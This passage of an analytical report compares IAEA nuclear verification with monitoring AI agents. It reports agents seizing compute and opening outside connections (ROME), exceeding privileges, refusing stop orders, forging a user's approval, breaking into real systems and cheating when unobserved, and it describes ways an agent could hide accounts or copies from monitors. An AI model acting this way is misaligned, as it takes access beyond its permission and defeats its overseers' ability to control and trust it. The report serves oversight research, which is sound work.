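The IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States adopt it on top of their older safeguards agreements, which inspectors had used mainly to check known nuclear sites. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that under the protocol a state must also report things such as uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these at 24 hours' notice, and they can ask to take samples almost anywhere else in the country.

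The longer list makes omissions more informative. The older agreements allowed a state to leave a centrifuge workshop unreported, but the protocol requires the state to report it, and Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to hide such places. Caretaker's company could do the same by requiring its agents to register every outside account, however trivial. The free trial account would then be suspicious because it wasn't on the register, although a badly configured agent might also fail to register one.

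Inspectors also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories check the samples for tiny particles of uranium and plutonium. Such particles can survive a thorough cleaning. Baute calls environmental sampling one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification.

Trade records and satellite images are less conclusive. From 2002 the IAEA reviewed every contract to export goods to Iraq, looking for items that could help a hidden programme and for choke points in its supply. Baute says even this detailed information was far from enough to establish what was happening in the country. Commercial satellite images helped inspectors prepare visits, but couldn't show whether nuclear work was going on inside a building. Defectors could embellish or invent their stories. Baker compares a sensible combination of these methods to pooled testing for a disease, in which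 a cheap test covers many people and a more precise one checks suspicious results.

Acquisition path analysis, which Caretaker's engineers borrowed to estimate breakout time, also helps the IAEA decide where to look. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) sets three aims for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements: detecting the removal of declared material, secret production at declared sites, and undeclared material or work anywhere in the state. The possible paths include steps a state would have to take in secret. Analysts set technical objectives for detecting those steps and choose inspections to meet them. Previously, inspectors relied more on a standard list of activities.

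For example, a state with reactors can't make a plutonium bomb from its used fuel without a reprocessing plant. If the IAEA is confident that the state has no such plant, declared or secret, it can spend less effort on the used fuel and more on the state's enrichment plants. But if the state does have a secret reprocessing plant, the IAEA will be spending too little effort on the used fuel.

Caretaker's engineers can include hidden steps in the same analysis. If Caretaker ran the 240 hours of testing for a lockout on servers rented elsewhere, those hours would not appear in the ledger. But Caretaker would still have to send scripts out of the company's network and bring results back, so the engineers should watch outgoing connections as well as server hours.

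### What the inspection record can prove

Baker also reviewed how well each system had worked. Under the older agreements alone, the IAEA failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and related purchases by South Korea. After Israel bombed a building in Syria, the IAEA took several years to conclude that it had very likely been a reactor. The older agreements did better at their intended purpose, since no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards.

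The combination of a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol has had no known major failure. Baker reports the same for the strongest systems that verify missile treaties and nuclear test bans. For example, the international sensor network for nuclear tests detected all six tests North Korea is known to have carried out.

That is a good record, but the protocol has hardly faced a serious attempt to evade it. Baker found no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret fuel plant while applying the protocol. A perfect score on a few attempts is also weak evidence, because a system that missed 63 percent of attempts would still have a 5 percent chance of catching three out of three. By the same standard, a system that caught ten out of ten could still be missing about a quarter of attempts.

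Iran is the nearest thing to a test. While it was applying the protocol, inspectors took samples at three suspect locations and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Other governments had told the inspectors about at least some of these locations. Baker counts this as a success, though the details were still unclear in 2023. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) has since linked the locations to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, so the samples revealed work that was roughly fifteen years old or more. Detecting such old traces is impressive, but it's weak evidence that inspectors would find a new secret plant before it had made enough material for a bomb.

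There could also be secret nuclear programmes that nobody has found. Baker thinks there are probably few, because states that build a bomb often want others to know about it, and new governments sometimes reveal their predecessors' programmes. The first reason is persuasive for finished bombs but much weaker for latent capability. A state that hides a small enrichment plant as insurance has no deterrent to advertise and strong reasons to keep the plant secret. An AI agent that had hidden a spare copy of itself would have no more reason than that state to reveal what it had hidden.

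Baker adds that the IAEA depends heavily on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look. It has no process for finding secret sites that is as thorough as its checks on declared ones. The record therefore partly reflects the work of spies and satellites, which Caretaker's company doesn't have.

The IAEA reports how often it can't reach a firm conclusion. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, and it was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared material or activities. It could vouch only for declared material in another 31 states, which had no Additional Protocol. In 2025, 75 states had the full conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation, according to an EU statement (2026).

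A country can lack the IAEA's conclusion without being accused of anything. Ukraine, for example, lacks it because the war keeps inspectors from some of its nuclear material. The conclusion also isn't a guarantee, and the IAEA says that absolute assurance isn't possible.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, worry that detection of secret nuclear work could fall behind concealment. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after crises such as Iraq, while commercial demand steadily improves many of the tools that could help a state hide its work. Their model gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment 20, then compares how fast each might grow. These numbers are illustrative, so the model can't show when concealment would overtake detection. But the historical pattern is convincing, and a cloud company in China has already had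 a small crisis with an AI agent.

### How a firewall exposed ROME

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of the coding agent ROME, describes an incident during the agent's training. They were using reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards as an agent attempts many tasks. ROME could run code and use other tools, but only inside a sandbox that should have isolated it from other systems.

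Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers had seen no sign of this in the training results.

They first treated it as an ordinary security incident, suspecting that an outside attacker had broken in or that someone had set the rules for outgoing traffic incorrectly. These were sensible guesses, because criminals often break into servers to mine cryptocurrency. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

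The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They read the logs of those episodes and found that the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic.

In one case, the agent had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. Such a connection can let someone outside access the server, because many firewalls restrict incoming traffic more than outgoing traffic. The agent had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining. Neither action was in the task instructions or needed to complete the tasks.

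Matching times are stronger evidence when the agent runs code less often. Suppose an agent runs code 10 percent of the time, and eight alerts all fall within those periods. If the alerts had nothing to do with the agent, the chance of this would be 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. If the agent runs code 90 percent of the time, the chance is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, so the match is almost no evidence. The account of ROME doesn't include such figures. It's convincing mainly because the developers could use the matching times to find the agent's own commands.

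The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning. It fits the definition of power-seeking, since the agent took computing power and access that its tasks didn't need. But the account doesn't establish why ROME did this. It might have been gathering resources because they are useful for many goals, or repeating commands from its training material, which included about a million software repositories and examples of system administration from developer forums. It might also have been following someone else's instructions in text it read during a task.

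Knowing who controlled the outside address and who would have received the mined currency would help to separate these explanations, but the account includes neither fact. It also omits how much computing power the agent diverted and how many episodes were involved. The developers could have rerun the same tasks with small changes, such as removing the reward or the suspicious text, to see whether the behaviour disappeared. They instead describe sorting the problems they found into categories and building new safety training and tests around them.

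*Let It Flow* is good evidence that an agent can take undeclared resources without being told to, but weak evidence about why the agent took them. The firewall was still useful because its alerts didn't depend on anyone guessing the reason in advance.

### Volt Typhoon and access that nobody uses

Cryptocurrency mining is relatively easy to detect because it keeps processors busy for long periods and has to communicate with computers outside the network. An intruder who gets access and then does almost nothing with it is much harder to find, as US agencies learned from a group of human hackers called Volt Typhoon.

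In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and several partners described the group in a joint advisory. They attribute the group to the Chinese government, which denies involvement. The hackers had entered the networks of organisations that provide communications, energy, transport and water in the United States and its territories, including Guam. They had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years.

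The agencies found that the hackers did very little in a network after exploring it. They took few of the secrets that spies normally want, and many of their targets had little intelligence value. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services during a major crisis or conflict with the United States. At one water utility, the hackers had reached information that could have let them log in to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

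This is a nearly pure case of latent capability, because the hackers had the access and presumably the skill to do harm but had not yet done it. It also shows why independent records aren't always enough, since a company could have had a complete record of a login and still seen nothing strange about it. The group mostly used real employees' accounts and the administrative tools already on the machines, so much of its activity resembled routine maintenance. It sometimes deleted log entries, and it sent its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers so that connections seemed to come from nearby.

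The agencies advise organisations to store logs out of an intruder's reach. They also advise learning what normal activity looks like, because organisations can't otherwise recognise unusual activity in an administrator's account. This would be difficult for Caretaker's engineers, because Caretaker is an administrator whose normal activity already includes changing passwords and moving files.

Records are most likely to reveal access when someone obtains or uses it. In between, a stolen password can sit in a file for years without causing any traffic. But passwords change, so the Volt Typhoon hackers returned to some victims to collect new ones, and copied one organisation's password data twice in nine months. A company that changes its passwords more often forces intruders to return more often, which gives it more chances to notice them.

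### Who holds records on agents

In each of these cases, the decisive evidence came from something the actor couldn't fully control. North Korea could choose what to write in its declaration, but it couldn't change how fast plutonium decays. Iraq had to supply a plant with electricity even if it renamed the plant. Alibaba Cloud ran the firewall, although ROME could run commands inside its sandbox.

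Other organisations also hold records that an AI agent can't easily change. Each of them sees only part of what the agent does.

| Record holder | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Which account rents servers, how hard they work, and where they connect | Whether the customer is a person or an agent, what the work is for, and accounts at other providers |
| Payment firm | Who paid whom, when and how much | What a rented server does, and anything that was free or stolen |
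| Network operator | The addresses at each end of a connection, its timing and the amount of data | The content of encrypted traffic, and activity inside a single data centre |
| Model developer | What a hosted model reads and writes | Copies of a model that run on someone else's servers |

Each of these could miss Caretaker's free trial account. The payment firm would have no record because Caretaker paid nothing. The second cloud provider would see a new customer with an ordinary company email address. The network operator would see encrypted traffic to a popular cloud service.

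Caretaker's company is better placed than any of them, because it knows it has no business with the second provider. Its email system would have received a message confirming the account, and its network equipment would have recorded the connections. Caretaker could delete the message, but not the network records if the company kept them on a separate system. An engineer could find the mismatch in a few minutes by comparing those records with the register of approved accounts, but this would happen only if someone had made the comparison a regular job.

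ROME's developers had a similar advantage because they could see both the firewall alerts and the agent's logs. If an agent moved to servers outside its company, the evidence would be split between two organisations. The new provider might detect mining and close the account without learning which agent had opened it, and the company might see a short burst of outgoing data but not find out where it went.

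Sharing all the records would solve this problem, but it would also reveal the private business of millions of people. It seems more realistic for large cloud providers to tell a company whenever someone opens an account using one of its email addresses. That would expose Caretaker's trial account on the first day. But if Caretaker signed up with an invented name and a free email address, the provider wouldn't know which company to notify.

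## Do agents gather more than their tasks need?

How closely a company should watch an agent like Caretaker depends partly on how often such agents take more than they need. ROME did so during its training, but a single incident isn't enough to estimate a rate. Researchers have begun to estimate the rate by putting agents in controlled settings where extra access is available and counting how often they take it.

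### The SysAdmin experiment

SysAdmin is the test most like Caretaker's job. Azarm and colleagues had seven language models administer a Linux computer inside a sandbox. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. Each run was one long conversation with ten tasks and up to 25 turns per task. The agent could see the names of upcoming tasks and the results of automated tests on its work. At every turn, it gave a command and briefly explained its thinking.

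The researchers compared what an agent took with the minimum its task required and counted any excess as power-seeking. Using higher privileges didn't count if the task needed them. One task was to create a user called "auditor" who could only read log files. An agent that also gave itself permanent administrator rights would have exceeded the minimum. In another task, the agent had to secure remote logins, and adding its own key so that it could get back in later counted as power-seeking.

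In half of the runs, the researchers threatened to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. They also told the agent, in half of the runs with the threat and half of those without it, that they would review its work for shortcuts. Each model did ten runs in each of the four resulting conditions, for a total of 400 tasks per model and 2,800 overall.

An AI judge read the record of every task and flagged 51 of them, or 1.82 percent. The rate was 2.00 percent with neither message, 2.14 percent with the review notice alone, 2.14 percent with both, and 1.00 percent with the threat alone. The sample is too small to show that threats make agents behave better. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the threat alone and 14 of 700 with neither message, but reliably distinguishing a 1 percent rate from a 2 percent rate takes about 2,300 tasks in each condition.

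Two human reviewers then examined all 51 flags and upheld 40, which lowered the overall rate to 1.43 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest corrected rate, at 5.56 percent, and accounted for more than half of the upheld flags. The rate was 1.54 percent for GPT-5.2, 1.03 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.78 percent for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, 0.28 percent for GPT-5 mini, and zero for Grok 4 Fast.

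To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and to carry on after a signal to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these positive-control runs. But an agent openly following such instructions is much easier to spot than one that quietly keeps an extra credential. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the model was grading its own runs.

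The judge flagged long tasks at the highest rate, 8.7 percent of those that took 16 to 20 turns against 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. The pattern held when the researchers compared runs of the same task, so differences between tasks don't fully explain it. Part of the ninefold difference probably arises because an agent has several times as many chances to overstep in 18 turns as in four. The pattern was clear within only two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini may simply have become more confused as its tasks went on.

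### Confusion and early exits

Gemini 2.5 Pro started on tasks that were only listed as upcoming. After repairing a set of broken scripts, it analysed some log files, although nobody had asked it to and it had been given only the later task's name. In another run it finished its work, then invented a data-processing project and installed two tools for it. This was more than the task needed, and the judge flagged it. But the agent's stated reasoning was about getting through its work, and the extra tools gave it no useful control over the machine. Azarm and colleagues did not separate such cases out, and they acknowledge that Gemini's score would have been lower if they had.

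Claude Opus 4.6's behavior is harder to classify. When threatened with termination, it often went back to fix tasks it had failed, and it openly stated that its goal was to raise its pass rate above 70 percent. The judge scored this as self-preservation, but it could equally be compliance with the threat's demands.

Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record partly because it gave up early, usually after four or five turns. It completed at most 43 percent of its tasks, while Opus completed 75 to 81 percent. An agent that stops early has few opportunities to collect anything, so a company that replaced Grok 4 Fast with a more persistent model couldn't assume that the new model would also score zero.

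The total also leaves out refusals to stop, which Azarm and colleagues scored separately even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. They sometimes interrupted a task with a security alert that told the agent to stop and included the verification code from its original instructions. Opus rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, usually treating the code as stolen. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and asked for credentials that didn't exist. There was some reason to suspect the alerts, because real attackers send fake ones. But an agent that disputes a genuine stop order adds to the response time, which reduces the warning margin.

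The researchers also told the judge not to flag unneeded administrator privileges if using them was standard practice. This keeps the count of power-seeking low and sensible, but an overseer concerned with what agents hold would also want to know about those privileges.

### The tasks that nobody reviewed

The corrected rates assume that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were benign, but the reviewers read only some of them. They started with a random sample of 51 and agreed with the judge on every one. They continued sampling with the same result, then inferred that the judge was also right about the rest.

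The reviewers found no power-seeking in a sample of 51 unflagged tasks, but they could have missed many cases. If 5.7 percent of the unflagged tasks had contained power-seeking, the reviewers would still have had a 5 percent chance of finding none in that sample. That would be about 157 missed cases on top of the 40 they confirmed, for a true rate of 7 percent instead of 1.4. The further sampling lowers this upper limit by an amount that depends on how many tasks they read. To rule out 40 or more missed cases with the same confidence, they would have needed to find none in about 200 unflagged tasks.

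Missed cases are also likely to be subtle, and a reviewer reading the same record as the judge would have trouble with them too. For example, an extra file might be a normal backup.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose a company used the same judge to monitor real work. The judge wrongly flagged 11 of the 2,760 tasks that counted as benign, so its false-alarm rate was about 0.4 percent. That sounds excellent, but the share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the behaviour is:

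share of alarms that are real = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Here *r* is the true rate of power-seeking, *s* is the chance that the judge catches a real case, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If *r* is 1 in 10,000 and the judge catches every real case, a million tasks contain 100 real cases. The judge flags these and about 4,000 harmless tasks, so only about one alarm in forty is real.

| True rate | Real alarms per million tasks | False alarms per million tasks | Share that are real |
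|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43%, as in SysAdmin | 14,300 | 3,900 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.25% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. Most of its flags in SysAdmin were correct because power-seeking was fairly common there. In a setting where power-seeking is rare, the same flag would be much weaker evidence of it.

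Whether this is a problem depends on how many tasks the agents do. Caretaker handles about 1,560 tickets a year, so at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 its engineers would see about six false alarms a year and a real one about every six years. They could easily investigate six alarms a year, but after forty false ones they might not look carefully at the next. A large provider whose agents did a million tasks a day would get 4,000 false alarms daily and need a second check. If that check cleared 95 percent of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, a third of the remaining alarms would be real.

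Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had been on the internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found four incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An earlier, quicker search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident.

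### Adding pressure

SysAdmin mostly gave agents ordinary work and waited. *PropensityBench* (2025) instead gives a model tools, a task and strong incentives to take a dangerous shortcut, and records which tools it uses. The paper argues that these incentives are needed because leading models have so much safety training that they will rarely choose a harmful option in a neutral setting. An AI system writes the scenarios, and software checks that each one can be solved.

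Testing agents under pressure can expose tendencies that would take thousands of ordinary tasks to appear. But the rates from such a test can't go into the base-rate formula on their own, because most tasks don't put an agent under that kind of pressure. An overseer would also have to know how often real work does.

A low rate can also hide what a model would do if it got further. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied conflicts in which a model could save its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They presented the same conflicts in several ways, from a choice between two answers to a simulated mailbox where the model had to discover the facts by using tools. They then split the harm rate in two:

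harm rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In the simulated environments, Jaipersaud and Creager found that low harm rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision, and much less from refusals. The more the model had to discover for itself, the lower the harm rate fell. For example, if a model does harm in 5 of 100 runs, refuses in 5 and never reaches a decision in the other 90, its harm rate is only 5 percent, even though it chooses harm in half the runs where it makes a decision.

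The test covered only one older open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and it measured harm done to protect a goal, which is different from collecting spare servers. Still, the arithmetic applies to any test of agents, including Grok 4 Fast's result of zero. It also means that a more skilful model could do more harm even if its preferences stayed the same, because it would more often reach the point where it has to choose.

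### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models that Azarm and colleagues tested in SysAdmin. Their newest models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The main source of more recent evidence is the system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that its developer publishes at release.

The most detailed findings on access are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The card came out in September, and Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). How often the 5.1 model overstepped depended heavily on the situation.

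| Situation | Behaviour | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A login screen, with no password supplied | Trying to guess the login details | 100% of runs |
| The same login screen | More serious attempts to get past it | About 20% of runs |
| Training tasks of all kinds | Using or looking for credentials it shouldn't have | 0.43% of episodes |
| Use inside Anthropic | Working around restrictions to finish a task | Under 0.01% of monitored responses |

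Every Claude model Anthropic tested guessed at the login screen. The company traced this behavior in the 5.1 model to training tasks that had accidentally rewarded it. About half of its computer-use training tasks either encouraged some form of cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic has removed those tasks from future training for now.

None of these four numbers is the model's true propensity to overstep, because nearly all everyday responses offer no opportunity to do so, while every case in the login test does. If Caretaker ran on this model, its engineers would learn more from counting how often it runs into access restrictions than from any overall average.

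Some of the cases from inside Anthropic involved resources directly. In one, an experiment needed computing power that the model could free by deleting another job. The deletion required the user's approval, so the model made up a quotation in which the user approved it. Anthropic says that the model was trying to finish the user's task in such cases, and it found no long-term strategic deception. Compared with Claude Opus 5, the 5.1 model was slightly more willing to bypass approval steps but slightly less inclined to explore the limits of its access for no reason. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model is "overeager" rather than seeking control for its own sake. That reading seems fair, although an overeager agent that forges an approval gets the same access as a scheming agent that does so.

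An earlier model, Mythos 5, overstepped far more often in a harder setting. The UK AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

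OpenAI reports a large improvement on a similar problem. When a task was difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In simulated browsing and office work, OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take actions such as unauthorised transactions or excessive access. The drop from 48 percent is too large to be luck in any reasonable number of trials, but it is less certain that Astra's true rate is zero unless there were many trials.

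### Whether models behave better when they recognise a test

There are good reasons to find these results reassuring. In ordinary administrative work, seven models from four developers seldom took more than they needed, and much of the excess looks like the result of confusion. Reports from real use are also reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes other parts of Anthropic's latest risk assessment but tentatively agrees that the risk from misaligned behaviour is still low.

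The argument against this is that models increasingly recognise tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reported that Opus 4.6, one of the SysAdmin models, had worked out which web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Azarm and colleagues tried to prevent this by making their sandbox realistic, and they checked the agents' stated thoughts for signs of suspicion. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found when it examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limit of its assessment, that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

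Models also seem increasingly aware of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects figures from Anthropic's examination of its models' internal workings during safety tests. Signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice appeared in 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the behaviour changes, or even in which direction.

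One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With that line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only cheating in one environment. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the models believed they were being tested.

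If awareness hid excess access to the same degree, a measured rate of 1.4 percent would mean about 7 percent in real work. That adjustment is probably too large for SysAdmin, because its models were older and telling them about a review didn't reduce the number of flags. Assuming that Fable 5.2 and its successors need no adjustment would be unwise.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. In the four incidents from Anthropic's large search, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into real systems. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may be less careful, so tests can overstate propensity as well as understate it. After these incidents and the UK institute's findings, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models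 from "very low" to "low".

Low rates are therefore decent evidence that agents don't routinely gather extra resources during short, ordinary tasks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a capable agent would accumulate resources over months, because none of these tests ran long enough to show it.

### Convenience or preparation

Suppose Caretaker keeps the credential for deleting backups after the disk problem is fixed. It might have lost track of the credential, want to avoid asking for it again next month, or want it for something outside its job. A count of excess holdings would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, testers have to change the circumstances and check whether Caretaker still keeps the credential.

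| Change to the test | If the agent is confused | If it wants convenience | If it is preparing for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it that no similar tasks are coming | Keeps as much as before | Keeps less | Keeps as much as before |
| Make it quick and easy to get the credential again | Keeps as much as before | Keeps less | Keeps less only if it expects to be able to ask |
| Offer spare credentials, only some of which lie on a route to the harm | Keeps them at random | Keeps those its tickets use | Favours those on the route |

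The last row is the most useful because only it distinguishes confusion from preparation. The credentials can be fakes that open nothing, so the test is safe to run. Each dangerous credential should be paired with a harmless one that is equally useful for the agent's tickets. Otherwise the agent might prefer the dangerous one simply because powerful credentials are useful for many jobs.

The test must also last long enough for the agent to use what it saved. A SysAdmin run ended after ten tasks, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that future tests should cover days or weeks. In a case from Anthropic's monitoring, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a workaround during an outage of an automatic permission check and saved it for future outages. It probably did so for convenience, but confirming that would require seeing what the model was working on when it next opened the file.

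Detecting rare behaviour requires tests that are large as well as long. If an agent sets something aside for its own purposes in 1 task out of 10,000, a test the size of SysAdmin has a 24 percent chance of containing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 30,000 tasks.

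## Which warning signs have proved informative

No one has watched AI agents for long enough to know which early signs come before a harmful buildup. Nuclear analysts, however, have been judging other countries' plans since the 1940s, and researchers can now use declassified files to compare many of those judgements with what happened.

### Better forecasts after 1958

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored US assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them. The assessments came from National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint view of the US intelligence agencies and usually looked ten years ahead. Miller counted an assessment as right if it gave an outcome better than even odds and the outcome happened, or worse than even odds and it didn't. About a fifth were too vague to score because they used words such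 as "could" or "might". Of the 199 that Miller could score, 78 percent were right.

That average hides a large change, which appears in the paper's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

| Forecast | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| The country would seek weapons | 43.8% right (of 32) | 84.3% right (of 51) |
| The country would not | 63.6% right (of 11) | 87.6% right (of 105) |

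In 1957–58, analysts forecast a weapons effort in 78 percent of the cases where there was one and 72 percent of the cases where there wasn't, so their forecasts were almost worthless as a warning. In 1960–66, the figures were 77 percent and 8 percent.

The usual measure of how informative a sign is compares these two chances:

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if there is a buildup ÷ chance of the sign if there is none

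A warning sign's likelihood ratio is the number by which it multiplies the odds, so a ratio of 1 is useless and a ratio of 10 turns odds of 1 to 100 into 1 to 10. The analysts' forecasts had a ratio of about 1.1 in 1957–58 and 9.6 in 1960–66. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 42 to 5 percent of all assessments, while missed weapons efforts stayed at 8 or 9 percent.

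Miller thinks the agencies learned from their early failures. In the 1950s they wrongly attributed weapons ambitions at least twice each to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany, but in the 1960s they judged the same seven countries much more accurately. The improvement was greatest for countries the agencies had picked out as intelligence targets in 1958. The Brier score for those countries fell from 0.520 to 0.065. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would score zero and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

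Miller's appendix tests several other explanations:

- President Kennedy gave nonproliferation a higher priority, but took office in 1961, after the forecasts had improved.
- The partial test ban treaty of 1963 and the NPT of 1968 also came too late.
- Corona spy satellites arrived at about the right time, in 1959. But the nuclear sites they photographed were mostly in countries such as China, India and Israel, not in Japan or the European allies where the forecasts improved.
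- The board that supervised the estimates changed little between 1958 and 1960, when accuracy rose from 56 to 92 percent.
- Analysts didn't improve their scores by becoming vaguer, since the share of vague assessments fell slightly.

Learning is the most likely remaining explanation, but the argument rests on a single jump between two estimates, and six countries account for nearly half of the assessments. Many of the forecasts also covered ten years, so nobody could have known by 1960 which of the 1957 forecasts had failed. The agencies may have learned less from their mistakes than from better reporting on the countries they had chosen to watch. Whatever the cause, the improvement lasted. Miller scored a similar estimate from 1974 and found that 89 percent of it was right.

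### Do analysts see too much or too little?

In a 2018 article for Good Authority, a political science site, Bollfrass gives US intelligence an even better record. Bollfrass searched government archives to compare how accurately US, British, West German and East German agencies had tracked nuclear programmes during the Cold War. The US and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, and the German estimates about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

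Other scholars believe that US agencies have chronically predicted too much proliferation, mostly because they infer intent from capability. Levite's complaint about alarmist analysts is an example of this view. The habit extends beyond nuclear proliferation. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, estimates made between 1946 and 1952 relied on worst-case assumptions and put the Soviet Union's ability to attack the West one and a half to two years away. They didn't address how likely war was, and the predicted date kept moving later as the years passed.

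Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006) examined intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build a nuclear bomb. It found that the United States had overestimated their programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for reasons related to policy. Koch's magazine profile of Montgomery, *Weapons grade*, counts nine overestimates among the 16 cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery noted, for example, that US warnings about North Korea grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations between the two countries worsened.

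Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers studied different questions. Miller scored judgements about a country's intentions, whereas Bollfrass, and Montgomery and Mount, were mostly concerned with how far a programme had got. Analysts can wrongly conclude that one country wants a bomb and also fail to notice how close another is to having one.

The choice of cases also affects how accurate analysts appear. Every state in Montgomery and Mount's sample had probably tried to build a bomb, so the sample could not include false accusations against states that had not. If analysts assessed 100 countries, ten of which had weapons programmes, and misjudged only the progress of five of those ten, they would be right about 95 percent of all the countries but 50 percent of those with programmes.

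The period also matters. The worst false alarms in Miller's data are from 1957–58, before the years covered by Bollfrass's ten-to-one ratio. In 1960–66, missed weapons efforts outnumber false alarms in Miller's data too, but only by 13 to 8.

Counting documents instead of countries weakens the case for chronic overestimation. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller reused a later version of Montgomery and Mount's data, covering 60 assessments of 15 countries. Miller's percentages work out to 21 underestimates, 18 overestimates and 21 correct assessments. The split is still far from ten to one, probably because Bollfrass used different documents and scoring rules. All of these counts depend on what governments have declassified, and governments may be slower to release their most embarrassing mistakes.

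Intelligence agencies could have settled more of this by scoring their own estimates. Friedman (2014), in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, points out that US intelligence has never done so systematically, and has instead held inquiries into its famous failures. Smith, writing from inside the CIA in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, admits to giving a "vague and unconvincing" answer whenever trainees asked how accurate the estimates had been.

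Analysts have little to correct their confidence when their judgements aren't scored. In 1957–58, only 6 of the 14 outcomes they treated as certain happened. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) collected over 60,000 judgements from nearly 2,000 national security officials and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. A company that monitors agents could avoid this problem by recording every alert and what it turned out to be, including the routine ones.

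### Statistical predictors

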